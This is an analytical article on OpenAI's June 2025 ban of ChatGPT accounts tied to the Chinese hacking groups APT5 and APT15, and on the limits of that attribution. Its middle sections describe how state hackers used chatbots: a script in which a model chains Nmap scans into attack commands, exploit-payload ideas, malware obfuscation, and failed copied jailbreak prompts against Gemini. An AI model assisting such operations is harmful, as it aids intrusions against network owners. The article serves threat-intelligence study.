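# OpenAI's June 2025 ban of ChatGPT accounts linked to the Chinese hacking groups APT5 and APT15

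## The two hacking groups and the reports on state-linked ChatGPT users before June 2025

On 5 June 2025 OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report with ten case studies of people who had used its models for scams, propaganda or hacking. In one, which also appears on its website as *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that used infrastructure "related to" two hacking groups publicly attributed to China. The users had asked for help with scripts, server set-up and research on US military technology. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

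Both groups had long careers behind them by then, and OpenAI had been publishing cases of this kind for more than a year.

### How hacking groups get their names

APT5 and APT15 are also known as Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. The Panda names come from CrowdStrike, a US security firm that uses "Panda" in its names for groups it ties to China. Mandiant, a security firm that is now part of Google, uses a number after the letters APT, which stand for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for government-backed hacking. Microsoft names groups after weather and uses "Typhoon" for those from China, as Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, CrowdStrike Partner to Bring Clarity to Threat Actor Identities* (2025) explains.

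Branding only partly explains the different names. Each firm names what it has observed, and Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) points out that two firms can match their names only where they have watched the same activity. Even a good match can become outdated, because groups work together, change their methods or take on new objectives. Three days before OpenAI's report, CrowdStrike (2025) announced a shared mapping with Microsoft that had already reconciled the two firms' names for more than 80 adversaries. But firms still introduce new names, as Google did in July 2026 when it renamed APT5 "Basalt Castle" and APT15 "River Castle". Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) warns that exact comparisons between firms' groups are rarely possible.

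Different firms' names for APT15 may match only loosely. Malpedia's *APT15*, an entry in an online reference work on malware, lists seventeen other names for the group. Three begin with "Bronze", which suggests that one firm divides into three what others treat as a single group. The name APT15 therefore refers to activity that several firms believe has a common author, not to a list of known people, so any statement that an account "belongs to APT15" is also imprecise.

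### APT5

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their techniques. Its entry *APT5* (2024) describes a China-based espionage group, active since at least 2007, that mainly targets the telecommunications, aerospace and defence industries in the United States, Europe and Asia. The group specialises in attacking network equipment, the devices that carry a company's traffic and let its staff log in from outside. It has sometimes broken into these devices with zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer has not yet fixed.

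Its work on Pulse Secure devices, which provide remote access to company networks, shows its skill. The intruders altered the devices' own program files to install a web shell, a hidden page through which they could send commands. They used one tool to clear the login records and another to stop certain events from being recorded. Where a victim changed its passwords often, they created their own administrator accounts to keep their access. They also named archives of stolen data to look like Windows updates.

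In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned organisations that APT5 had shown it could attack Citrix application delivery controllers, devices that manage traffic to a company's applications. An intruder who controls such a device can get past the normal login checks. The guidance, NSA's *APT5* (2022), mostly lists signs of intrusion: program files that differ from clean copies, gaps in the logs, and user activity for which the login system has no record of issuing a valid token. Press accounts, such as one in The Washington Times (2022), described APT5 as a Chinese state-backed group known for targeting telecommunications companies, though the guidance itself does not mention China.

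### APT15

APT15 does more diplomatic than industrial espionage. MITRE's *Ke3chang* (2017), which uses another name for the group, traces it back to at least 2010 and lists targets among governments, diplomats, militaries, oil companies and non-governmental organisations in Europe and the Americas. According to Malpedia, the group has used phishing to get into the networks of European foreign ministries.

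The best public account of how APT15 works dates from December 2021, when Microsoft, which then called the group Nickel, asked a federal court in Virginia for permission to seize the websites the group was using in its attacks. The court agreed within days. The seizure covered 42 domains, according to an Associated Press story in the South China Morning Post. Microsoft (2021) listed targets in 29 countries, many of them in Latin America. The company believed it had removed a key piece of the group's infrastructure but said the seizure would not prevent further hacking.

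In a technical post on the same day, Microsoft (2021) described an operation with the habits of an office. The hackers got in through email servers, document servers and remote-access equipment that their owners had not patched. They stole passwords, installed malware they had written themselves, and then came back at intervals for whatever was new. On 22 October, for instance, they searched several folders for files created since 19 October. Their sign-ins to victims' email accounts fell mostly between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Chinese time, Monday to Friday. (This second post is also more careful about names. It claims only "some common activity" with APT15 and two other labels, where the first post simply gives APT15 as another name for Nickel.)

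APT15, or a group close to it, was still active in 2024. SentinelLABS, the security firm SentinelOne's research arm, investigated an October 2024 intrusion into a South Asian government body, and that month detected someone probing SentinelOne's own servers. SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* attributes both with high confidence to actors connected with China. The link to APT15 is much weaker. The researchers "loosely associate" some of the activity with actors that overlap with APT15, partly because the intruders used a relay network, a set of rented servers or hijacked devices that passes on traffic to hide its origin. Several Chinese groups share that network, and the researchers acknowledged that a separate contractor might run it for more than one of them. MITRE also records APT15's use of a relay network that appears in its entry for APT5.

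APT5 was rewriting the software of login equipment, and APT15 was running scheduled thefts from foreign ministries, before either group could have used a chatbot. Any claim about what ChatGPT added to their work has to take these earlier abilities into account.

### The first disclosures, February 2024

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly named five state-affiliated groups that had used OpenAI's models. These were among the first such groups that AI companies exposed, and they did not include APT5 or APT15. Two were Chinese groups that Microsoft calls Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, and the other three were from Russia, North Korea and Iran, one from each country.

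Microsoft's knowledge of the attackers' infrastructure led OpenAI to the accounts. Microsoft's analysts were tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them working for states, and the servers and digital identities they used. The company collected activity from infrastructure it already knew to be hostile and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own platform and closed the accounts. This method is useful because it does not rely on the content of the prompts, many of which could have come from any system administrator. It presumably misses users who connect from machines that nobody is monitoring.

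Charcoal Typhoon's usual targets include governments, universities and communications companies, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the group's members researched companies and security tools, debugged code, generated scripts and wrote text that was probably meant for phishing. Microsoft also saw requests for advanced commands and deeper system access, the kind an intruder needs once inside a network.

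Salmon Typhoon has previously targeted US defence contractors and government agencies. Its members used the models to translate technical papers, look up public information on intelligence agencies and other hacking groups, fix coding errors, and find common ways to hide a process on a computer. Microsoft called this use exploratory. When the group asked for code that might have had a malicious purpose, the model declined.

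OpenAI said that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what people could already do with public non-AI tools. It based this judgement on earlier tests with outside security experts rather than on the five cases, and described the groups' activity as consistent with those tests. Microsoft had not yet seen the groups' use of AI produce any particularly novel attack technique, and it compared the models to "another productivity tool".

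Microsoft also proposed nine categories for describing uses of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and hoped to see them added to MITRE's catalogues.

| Category | What the attacker uses the model for |
|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and possible weak points |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts, for attacks or for routine tasks |
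| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating and drafting messages to approach or manipulate targets |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining the code that an attack delivers |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making hostile activity blend in with normal traffic |
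| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting round two-factor logins, CAPTCHAs and other access controls |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing or modifying tools, and planning operations |

Microsoft classed Salmon Typhoon's questions about foreign intelligence agencies as reconnaissance, for example, and its requests for help with coding errors as scripting. The categories sort requests only by kind. "Scripting" covers both an attack script and a few lines of code that tidy up a spreadsheet, so the number of labels given to a group doesn't measure harm. The list of nine categories was also incomplete, because Microsoft's profiles of the two Chinese groups used two labels that aren't on it, one for commands inside a compromised system and one for technical translation.

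### OpenAI's later reports and Google's study

OpenAI continued to publish such disclosures as a series. By 9 October 2024, when it published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI*, it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year. Most of the published examples involved propaganda rather than hacking. The Chinese hacking case was SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group that first surfaced in 2023. Its members targeted OpenAI itself, emailing employees while posing as ChatGPT users who needed support. Opening the attachment would have displayed a document of error messages while installing malware that gave the senders control of the computer, but OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails.

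As in February, the investigation began with information from outside OpenAI, this time a tip about the emails. Investigators then examined the campaign's infrastructure and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts on it. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) sorts the users' requests by Microsoft's categories. The users asked how to find servers still exposed to Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, and how to exploit the infrastructure of a prominent car manufacturer. They also asked which themes would interest government employees and what to name an attachment so that filters would let it through.

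The full report, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), found no sign of "meaningful breakthroughs" in anyone's ability to create substantially new malware. OpenAI concluded that its models did not appear to have given SweetSpecter "novel capabilities or directions" beyond what several public resources offered. Eight months later, it used almost the same sentence about the users connected with APT5 and APT15.

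OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), came out in February 2025. Its one case of state hackers concerned accounts potentially associated with North Korea, and OpenAI again reported that its models had either refused to answer or offered nothing new. While debugging code, the users revealed to OpenAI the web addresses where they kept malware that security firms apparently did not know about. OpenAI passed the addresses on, and several security products now detect the malware.

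Two other cases in the February report probably originated in China, but neither involved breaking into networks. In one, the operators planted anti-American articles in Latin American news outlets. In the other, they worked on a tool for monitoring social media, which they claimed fed reports on protests in the West to the Chinese security services. The tool's code most often referenced Llama, Meta's open-weight model, as its engine. Anyone can download Llama's parameters and run the model locally, so closing a ChatGPT account does not cut off access to it.

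In January 2025 Google, a competitor of OpenAI, published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a study of how government-backed hackers had used its assistant, Gemini. The study provides a check on OpenAI's findings and is broader than anything OpenAI had published on the subject. Google matched groups it already tracked to Gemini activity and found users among hacking groups from more than 20 countries, with Iranian and Chinese groups the heaviest users. Google's analysts likened the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. These groups researched the US military and American IT providers, wrote and repaired scripts, and asked how to move through a network after a break-in, gain higher privileges, take data out and avoid detection.

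Google reached much the same conclusion as OpenAI, that hackers were getting "productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It described the gains in more detail than OpenAI did, saying that generative AI let attackers work faster and at higher volume, and helped less skilled ones learn and build tools sooner. Attempts to get around Gemini's safety rules were crude, mostly using prompts copied from public websites, and they failed.

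The two companies' agreement gives their conclusion some support, since they looked at different products and partly different users. The support is limited because each could see only its own platform and neither had much reason to advertise its model as a good hacking tool. Their findings also describe the models of 2023 and 2024. In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that attackers had shifted within the previous year from using AI for productivity gains to using "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", and by May 2026 its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving to AI on an industrial scale.

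## The June 2025 report: who was banned and what they asked for

The case study on the accounts linked to APT5 and APT15 takes up about three of the 46 pages in OpenAI's report. OpenAI later republished a slightly shorter version on its website, dated 1 June 2025. That date is probably a placeholder for the month, since *New OpenAI Report* (Kurko, 2025) gives the release date as 5 June.

The users wrote to the models in Chinese and English. OpenAI says their activity came from "the same networks" and divides the users into subsets by the kind of work they did rather than by hacking group.

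### Research and support work

One subset of users did open-source research, collecting publicly available information on organisations and technical subjects. They also asked the models to modify scripts or troubleshoot systems. OpenAI mentions reNgine, which automates reconnaissance of web applications, and Selenium, which lets a program control a web browser and which developers mostly use to test websites. Here the aim was to get past login pages and capture authorisation tokens, the data a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. A thief with a valid token may not need the password. This is among the more clearly hostile items in the case, but OpenAI gives it only half a sentence, which says that the activity "included mention of" the tools, so the users may have been building something or just asking about it.

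The other subset did work that would look normal in any IT department. They asked for advice on firewalls and on nameservers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones. They packaged software for offline machines and wrote web apps, Android apps, and programs in C and Go. They also set up VPNs (encrypted connections that can hide a user's location), ran software in self-contained packages, and installed language models on their own machines, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek.

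Most of these requests would be harmless if they came from anyone else. In its next report, published in October 2025, OpenAI called such requests a "gray zone" and said it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges. The case for treating the support work as part of a hacking operation therefore depends heavily on who the users were.

### The five topics

OpenAI lists five topics on which the users generated content. Two involve routine steps in breaking into a network, though security staff also take these steps with permission. Some users wanted a script to try many username and password combinations on FTP servers, which store and transfer files. Some improved scripts that scan servers for particular ports, the numbered channels through which a machine offers services.

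The most ambitious topic was penetration testing run by a language model. A script would first send the model the results of a scan by Nmap, a free program that lists the machines on a network and the services they offer. The model would analyse the results and propose a command. The script would run the command and send back the output, which the model would use to choose the next one. The process could investigate what it found without human input, whereas someone using an ordinary chatbot would have to copy every command and result by hand.

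According to the list of topics, one threat actor "researched" how to do this with models including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The case study's table of activities also describes users generating penetration-testing scripts for OpenAI's API, the interface programs use to send requests to its models. Someone therefore probably had draft code, but OpenAI does not report that anyone ran the loop, either on a real target or in a trial.

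Another user was writing code to control a fleet of Android devices remotely. The code imitated swipes and clicks so that the devices would post and like content on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. This is unusual work for APT5 and APT15, which are known for stealing information. Fake engagement usually comes from propaganda campaigns and marketing firms.

The last topic was the US military and its technology. Several users looked for public information on US Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's special forces, and on satellite communications, including the locations of specific ground stations. They also asked about government staff identity cards and the equipment behind two classified networks, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. They wanted to know how the hardware and software worked and which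 companies supported it. The company names may have been most useful, since a supplier is normally easier to reach over the internet than a classified network, but OpenAI does not say what the users planned to do with them.

The web version leaves out the names of the models considered for penetration testing (ChatGPT and DeepSeek), the names of the two classified networks, the four social media platforms and the question about supplier companies. It still mentions the local DeepSeek installations. Its summary adds translation to the list of uses, although neither version describes any translation work. OpenAI does not explain the changes, but a wish to shorten the text would explain most of them.

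### The table of activities

In the case study, OpenAI also classifies seven sample activities using what it calls the "LLM ATT&CK Framework". All but two of the labels come from the list in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024).

| Activity | OpenAI's category | On Microsoft's 2024 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Researching vulnerabilities and generating penetration-testing scripts for OpenAI's API | Vulnerability research | Yes |
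| Converting ranges of internet addresses and scripting network reconnaissance | Scripting techniques | Yes |
| Extracting internet addresses and host names from pasted text | Infrastructure profiling | No |
| Asking about government identity verification and analysing telecoms infrastructure | Strategic planning | No |
| Controlling Android devices for social media manipulation | Scripting techniques | Yes |
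| Summarising vulnerability reports and generating ideas for exploit payloads | Vulnerability research | Yes |
| Generating ways to disguise malware and hinder its analysis | Payload crafting | Yes |

The last two rows describe the most plainly offensive work, which OpenAI mentions nowhere else in the case study. An exploit payload is the code that an attacker runs on a machine after using a flaw to get in. Code obfuscation, listed in the final row, means scrambling a program so that analysts and security software struggle to tell what it does. Makers of ordinary software also use it to protect their code from copying, but OpenAI states that here it was for malware. OpenAI should have given an example for each row, because "ideas" for a payload could mean a paragraph of general advice or something close to working code.

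The labels are imprecise. Microsoft had no separate category for strategic planning, though its resource development category includes "strategic operational planning". When a Russian military intelligence group researched satellite communications and radar, Microsoft classed the questions as reconnaissance. OpenAI classed fairly similar questions, about identity checks and telecoms, as strategic planning.

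OpenAI has also changed how it uses these labels. In June 2025, "infrastructure profiling" meant extracting addresses from pasted text. Four months later, OpenAI used the same label for criminals building their own control servers and tunnels, and it moved obfuscation from payload crafting to the category for evading detection. Differences in label counts between the reports therefore partly reflect changes in how OpenAI classifies activity.

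### How strong is the link to APT5 and APT15?

OpenAI writes that the accounts "used infrastructure related to" the two groups. It does not say what the infrastructure was, how it was related, or which group any user belonged to. The title, *Vixen and Keyhole Panda*, names the groups without that qualification. OpenAI links each name to a public MITRE profile of the group, but MITRE compiles its profiles from reports of past intrusions, so they cannot show that a particular ChatGPT user belongs to the group.

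Infrastructure is limited evidence of which group a hacker belongs to, because many Chinese groups use relay networks that somebody else runs. A hacker connects to an entry server and the traffic leaves through an exit node, which may be on another continent, so only the exit node's address is visible to the destination website.

Mandiant published a study of these networks in May 2024. One of its analysts, Michael Raggi, explains in Dark Reading's *Chinese 'ORB' Networks Conceal APTs, Render Static IoCs Irrelevant* that several groups may use a network at once, and their traffic may leave from the same addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection* reports that the groups use the networks temporarily and do not control them. An address may stay in a network for as little as 31 days, according to Computer Weekly's *ORBs*, so a matching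 address means little unless the dates match too.

MITRE ATT&CK's *SPACEHOP Activity* (2025) describes SPACEHOP as a relay network of leased servers that Chinese groups used from January 2019 to May 2024 to scan targets and exploit flaws in their systems. The entry, created in March 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI's report, lists only APT5 and APT15 as users. An investigator who traced ChatGPT accounts to SPACEHOP and looked it up in MITRE's catalogue would have found the same two names that OpenAI gives. Such a lookup would explain why OpenAI names two groups but never separates their users.

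OpenAI does not make that inference. Its case study never mentions SPACEHOP, and the company may have had private information that pointed to each group separately. The evidence that both groups used the network is also weaker than it looks, because MITRE ATT&CK cites only one source for it. Press accounts of Mandiant's study link the network more firmly to APT5 than to APT15. Dark Reading reports that APT5 used SPACEHOP in its 2022 campaign against Citrix devices, while Computer Weekly says only that the network has many nodes in regions that both groups target.

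Other relay networks are also possible, including the shared one SentinelOne described in its account of the 2024 intrusions. SentinelOne says that in Chinese espionage, a third party commonly manages infrastructure for several groups.

In April 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from nine other countries gave a similar warning in *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*. The advisory covers hijacked devices rather than leased servers like SPACEHOP's, but both make attribution difficult in the same way. The NCSC believes that most China-linked hackers now use covert networks and that several groups may share one. It cites evidence that Chinese security companies build and maintain these networks. One company ran a network that infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

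According to the advisory, hackers use covert networks for attacks and for deniable everyday browsing, including research on techniques and victims, which is close to what the ChatGPT users were doing. Some of the networks also have legitimate customers, so an address on one of them does not prove that its user is a hacker. NCSC says this makes attribution harder.

"The same networks" may mean an internet connection shared by people in one office, or a range of addresses shared by customers of one hosting company or VPN service, rather than a relay network. OpenAI also uses "network" for groups of accounts or people. In another case it bans "a small network of ChatGPT accounts", and at the end of this one it refers to "a network of PRC-affiliated threat actors". Activity that "came from" networks sounds more like internet addresses than accounts or people, but the wording is ambiguous. If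 the users did share an office, they might have been colleagues at a contractor with several clients. That would fit the mix of military research and social media work, though nothing OpenAI has published confirms it.

The topics of the requests do little to show which group made them. Satellites, telecoms and defence fit APT5's usual targets better than APT15's, but they would suit Salmon Typhoon and other Chinese groups just as well. Matching behaviour to a published profile is uncertain in any case. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) point out that attribution relies on the profiles in catalogues such as MITRE's, but researchers have barely examined how distinctive those profiles are.

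Security firms usually combine several kinds of evidence before they name a group. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, first sorts activity into clusters by infrastructure, capabilities such as malware, and victims. A cluster may later become a temporary group, and only then a named one.

OpenAI has published better evidence in other cases. In October 2025, it connected some Chinese-language accounts to two groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. Someone had opened at least one account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages, and some of the users' code resembled malware that the two firms had described, but OpenAI claimed only that the activity "overlapped" with their reports.

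The published evidence in the June case supports a link to Chinese state hacking better than a link to either APT5 or APT15. If Chinese espionage groups share a relay network, finding an account on it is a reason to suspect one of them but doesn't show which. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, makes a similar distinction about UAT-7810, a group that builds relay networks for others. Talos has high confidence that UAT-7810 is connected to China, because Chinese groups use its infrastructure, but it treats UAT-7810 and one of those users as separate groups. The requests in OpenAI's case strengthen the link to Chinese state hacking, since an ordinary customer of a relay service is unlikely to ask about both classified American networks and disguising malware. But a contractor or a third group that uses the same servers could also have made them.

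### What the case study omits

OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned, referring only to "multiple threat actors." It also gives no dates for the activity. It presents the cases as its work in the three months since its previous report, so the bans probably fell between late February and early June 2025, but the conversations may be older. OpenAI does not name the models used either, and its models of that period differed a good deal in how well they wrote code.

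The case study on APT5 and APT15 also doesn't say whether the models refused any requests or limited their answers, which makes the two most offensive activities hard to judge. The table's word "generating" suggests that the models answered, but not how fully. OpenAI gave more detail about other groups. In the same report, it says that its models gave another Chinese operation only general explanations of hacking tools. (It also says that those users asked less sophisticated questions than the hackers later in the report, so it evidently thought the users linked to APT5 and APT15 fairly competent.) In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had refused a Russian-speaking group's direct requests for exploits and for software that records keystrokes.

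OpenAI names no victims and does not say whether anyone used the scripts in an attack. It also does not explain how it found the accounts, though it did in the SweetSpecter case. Elsewhere in the June report, it credits its own abuse-detection system and a lead from Meta.

OpenAI shared the indicators with "industry partners" but published none, which is the omission that matters most for attribution. SentinelOne, by contrast, ended its account of the 2024 intrusions with lists of internet addresses, domains and file fingerprints. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold them, because publishing an address warns the hackers, and an address in a relay network may belong to the innocent owner of a hijacked router. But outside researchers would need those addresses, with dates, to check whether the accounts had come through SPACEHOP.

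## How the report was received and what the ban could achieve

OpenAI published little that others could check, so almost all coverage of the case only summarized its report, and several summaries were less careful than the original.

### Press coverage

General news organisations treated the report mainly as a story about Chinese propaganda. Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more Chinese groups abusing ChatGPT for malicious use* (2025) led with the growing number of Chinese groups using OpenAI's technology for covert operations, and noted that the operations were generally small and reached limited audiences. It gave the hacking case one sentence, which named neither group. Orru's *OpenAI Says Significant Number of Recent ChatGPT Misuses Likely Came From China* (2025), written for Dow Jones, stressed that four of the ten cases probably originated in China. The hacking case is one of the four, but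 Orru described only a propaganda operation.

*OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (Bond, 2025), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, did not mention the hacking. A photo caption with the story said that OpenAI had taken down ten "influence operations", four of them "likely run by the Chinese government". Both claims are inaccurate, because the ten cases included hacking and job scams, and OpenAI had said only that four probably originated in China. Private contractors, rather than the government, could have run those four.

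The trade press covered the hackers in more detail. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), Campus Technology's *OpenAI Report Identifies Malicious Use of AI in Cloud-Based Cyber Threats* and Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops* (Paganini, 2025) all named both groups and described their tasks. All three articles also made OpenAI's findings sound more certain than they were.

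| Source | OpenAI's wording | The article's wording |
|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | Users "sought help writing a script" to try passwords on FTP servers | Users worked on a script "that can break into FTP servers" |
| Campus Technology | One user "researched how to use LLMs" to automate penetration testing | The groups used ChatGPT "to support AI-driven penetration testing" |
| Campus Technology | Users "sought publicly available information" on military networks and other technology | "Their targets included US federal defense industry networks" |
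| Paganini | "we found no evidence" that the models gave the users novel capabilities | "the AI didn't give them capabilities beyond what public tools already offer" |

A password-guessing script gains access only if it guesses correctly, and OpenAI does not say that anyone finished this one or that it worked. The change on penetration testing is easier to defend, because OpenAI's own table of activities lists generating scripts for it. "Targets" is the most misleading of the four words because it suggests attacks on military networks, while OpenAI described only research.

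Paganini's change instead plays down the threat by turning a lack of evidence into a statement of fact. But of these six articles, only Paganini's mentions the finding. The Hacker News reported what the users had asked for, but not that OpenAI thought the answers had given them nothing new.

The report also drew attention from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, which published a brief a week later on Chinese efforts to recruit intelligence sources online. FDD's *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025) argued that commercial AI tools could increase the speed, scale "and possibly the success" of such work. The evidence for success was thin. In the case that best fits the brief's description, the users posed as consultants and drafted offers to pay for information, but OpenAI found only nine X accounts and one website,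 and few signs that anyone had replied. Bond quoted Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, as saying, "Better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes." Nimmo told reporters that the influence operations had not generally gained more engagement by using AI.

### The Chinese government's response

China's foreign ministry did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. Liu Pengyu, spokesman at the Chinese Embassy in Washington, called cyberspace "difficult to trace" in a statement that Orru quoted the same day. He asked that descriptions of cyber incidents rest on "sufficient evidence rather than groundless speculation and accusations".

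Liu did not address the hacking case or deny any particular finding. A government would probably issue such a statement whether or not the accusation was true, so it is little evidence of who the users were. The statement is still relevant to a real weakness in the accusation, since OpenAI had published no evidence for its attribution.

China appears to have made no later official statement on the case. In June 2026, when OpenAI accused Chinese users of running propaganda campaigns, the Chinese embassy said it was not familiar with the research but opposed "any groundless attacks or smears against China", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*.

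### Has anyone else confirmed the case?

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed OpenAI's report. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Linked to State-Sponsored Cyber Threat Groups* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national cyber-response team, only repeats what OpenAI reported, so it is not independent confirmation.

MITRE's catalogue provides little evidence either way. Its profile of APT5, last modified on 31 July 2026, lists no use of AI. But MITRE's *Threat Group-3390* (2017), a profile of another group, has the same modification date, so the July change may have been a bulk edit rather than a new review of APT5. The APT15 profile also lists no use of AI, but that version dates from 4 April 2025, two months before OpenAI's report.

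MITRE has also been slow to record this kind of activity. Since March 2024 its catalogue has had an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, which Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in a version from October 2025. The entry cites the February 2024 announcements by Microsoft and OpenAI, but its only example is Contagious Interview, which is not one of the five groups they named. The absence of APT5 and APT15 therefore doesn't suggest that MITRE doubted OpenAI. MITRE may have changed its profiles since then, because its *Updates* (2026) announces new AI-related techniques and revisions to groups in October 2026.

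Outside checks can change OpenAI's conclusions. In October 2024 it rated a Russian propaganda operation called Stop News as fairly influential, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM, which investigates foreign interference online, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fake. The operators had apparently used technical flaws to add their articles to the sites without the owners' knowledge, and OpenAI revised its assessment in October 2025. The researchers could check the partnerships because the websites were public, but outsiders have no comparable evidence to examine in the hacking case.

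### Criticism and defence

OpenAI was judging its own product, and its conclusion favored the company. Forrester, a market research firm, reviewed AI companies' threat reports in general, including OpenAI's series, and wrote in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." Distrust keeps some businesses from adopting AI, so AI companies want to show that they catch and stop abuse. The June case served that purpose well because OpenAI had caught users linked to well-known hacking groups, and its models had apparently given them nothing new.

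The hacking case also serves as an example in OpenAI's policy argument to the US government. Before describing any case, the report refers to OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a national AI plan. OpenAI calls for "common-sense rules" and "democratic AI", which includes preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI to control their citizens or threaten other states. In October 2025 it defined democratic AI as AI shaped by "the democratic principles America has always stood for".

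A year later, the policy message came closer to OpenAI's own business. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a network from China that campaigned against new US data centres, which AI companies need to run their models. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes on AI*, E&E News expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and AI supporters that foreigners were meddling in the debate, although OpenAI had no evidence that the campaign had swayed opinion widely.

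Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the most thorough criticism of the June 2025 disclosure, in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*. Bender started from the NPR story, whose only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports. Bender argued that casting China as the enemy supports the lobbying claim that regulation would make American companies lose to Chinese ones, and that it draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for building the tool and from the harm other users do with it. Bender also objected that a private company was taking on intelligence work without the limits that bind a government, such as the need for warrants.

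Bender was writing about propaganda, but the point about surveillance applies equally to the hackers, because OpenAI could describe their scripts only by examining what they had typed. The point about lobbying is harder to apply, because a motive to publish may influence which findings a company publishes but does not make them false. OpenAI does not explain how it chose its ten cases, so "four of ten" cannot show what share of all misuse comes from China. Dow Jones's headline about a "significant number" of recent misuses could lead readers to think it does.

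Forrester nevertheless defended the reports. It pointed out that security firms rarely reveal attacks on themselves, and that only the companies that run the models can see how attackers use them. Security teams that dismiss the reports as hype may miss useful warnings. OpenAI's industry partners can still use the unpublished indicators to block the hackers quietly.

These are good reasons to rely on OpenAI's account of what the users asked, though less so for who they were. Only OpenAI has the conversations, but other firms track the same hackers' servers, and some of the partners may have privately checked the accounts' link to the groups.

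### What a ban does

OpenAI disabled all the accounts it had connected with the activity. The users had to register again if they wanted to continue, and presumably lost their saved conversations. The investigation had given OpenAI "unusually broad visibility" into how the users worked, but after closing the accounts it could no longer observe them there. To keep watching, it would have had to continue serving people it believed to be state hackers.

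A ban hinders some users very little. In another case in the June report, a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. OpenAI also worked with the website that hosted the malware, which removed the code, and this probably did more damage than banning the accounts. OpenAI mentions no comparable takedown in the case linked to APT5 and APT15.

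Banned users also come back. OpenAI believes the people behind a Philippine operation, which it connected to a marketing company, tried several times to return after it closed their first accounts. The operators of Stop News were using ChatGPT again in 2025, a year after OpenAI exposed them. OpenAI says scammers often start again after a ban with small changes to their behaviour.

OpenAI did recognise these people when they returned, and it says it uses what it learns from its investigations to improve detection. State hackers may be harder to recognise than a marketing company. If OpenAI identified the June accounts by their use of a relay network, the users could have returned from different IP addresses within weeks. OpenAI has not said whether any of them tried to return.

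### Moving to other models

Some of the users in the June case were already setting up DeepSeek, an alternative to ChatGPT, on their own machines. OpenAI cannot see what anyone asks a local model, and DeepSeek may have been good enough for the routine scripting and server work that made up much of the activity in the case.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the groups it banned increasingly appeared to use several models. The Stop News operators, for example, had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI also learned that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024. The actor may have switched to Anthropic's models because of the ban, or may have been using both companies' products all along.

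A case OpenAI published in February 2026 shows more directly how little a refusal can achieve. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found posts online that matched the report, though hardly anyone had seen them.

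The user's other reports described running AI models locally, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI could not confirm this. If the reports are accurate, the user came back to ChatGPT for editing despite having other models, so losing the account may have been at least an inconvenience. OpenAI also learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back.

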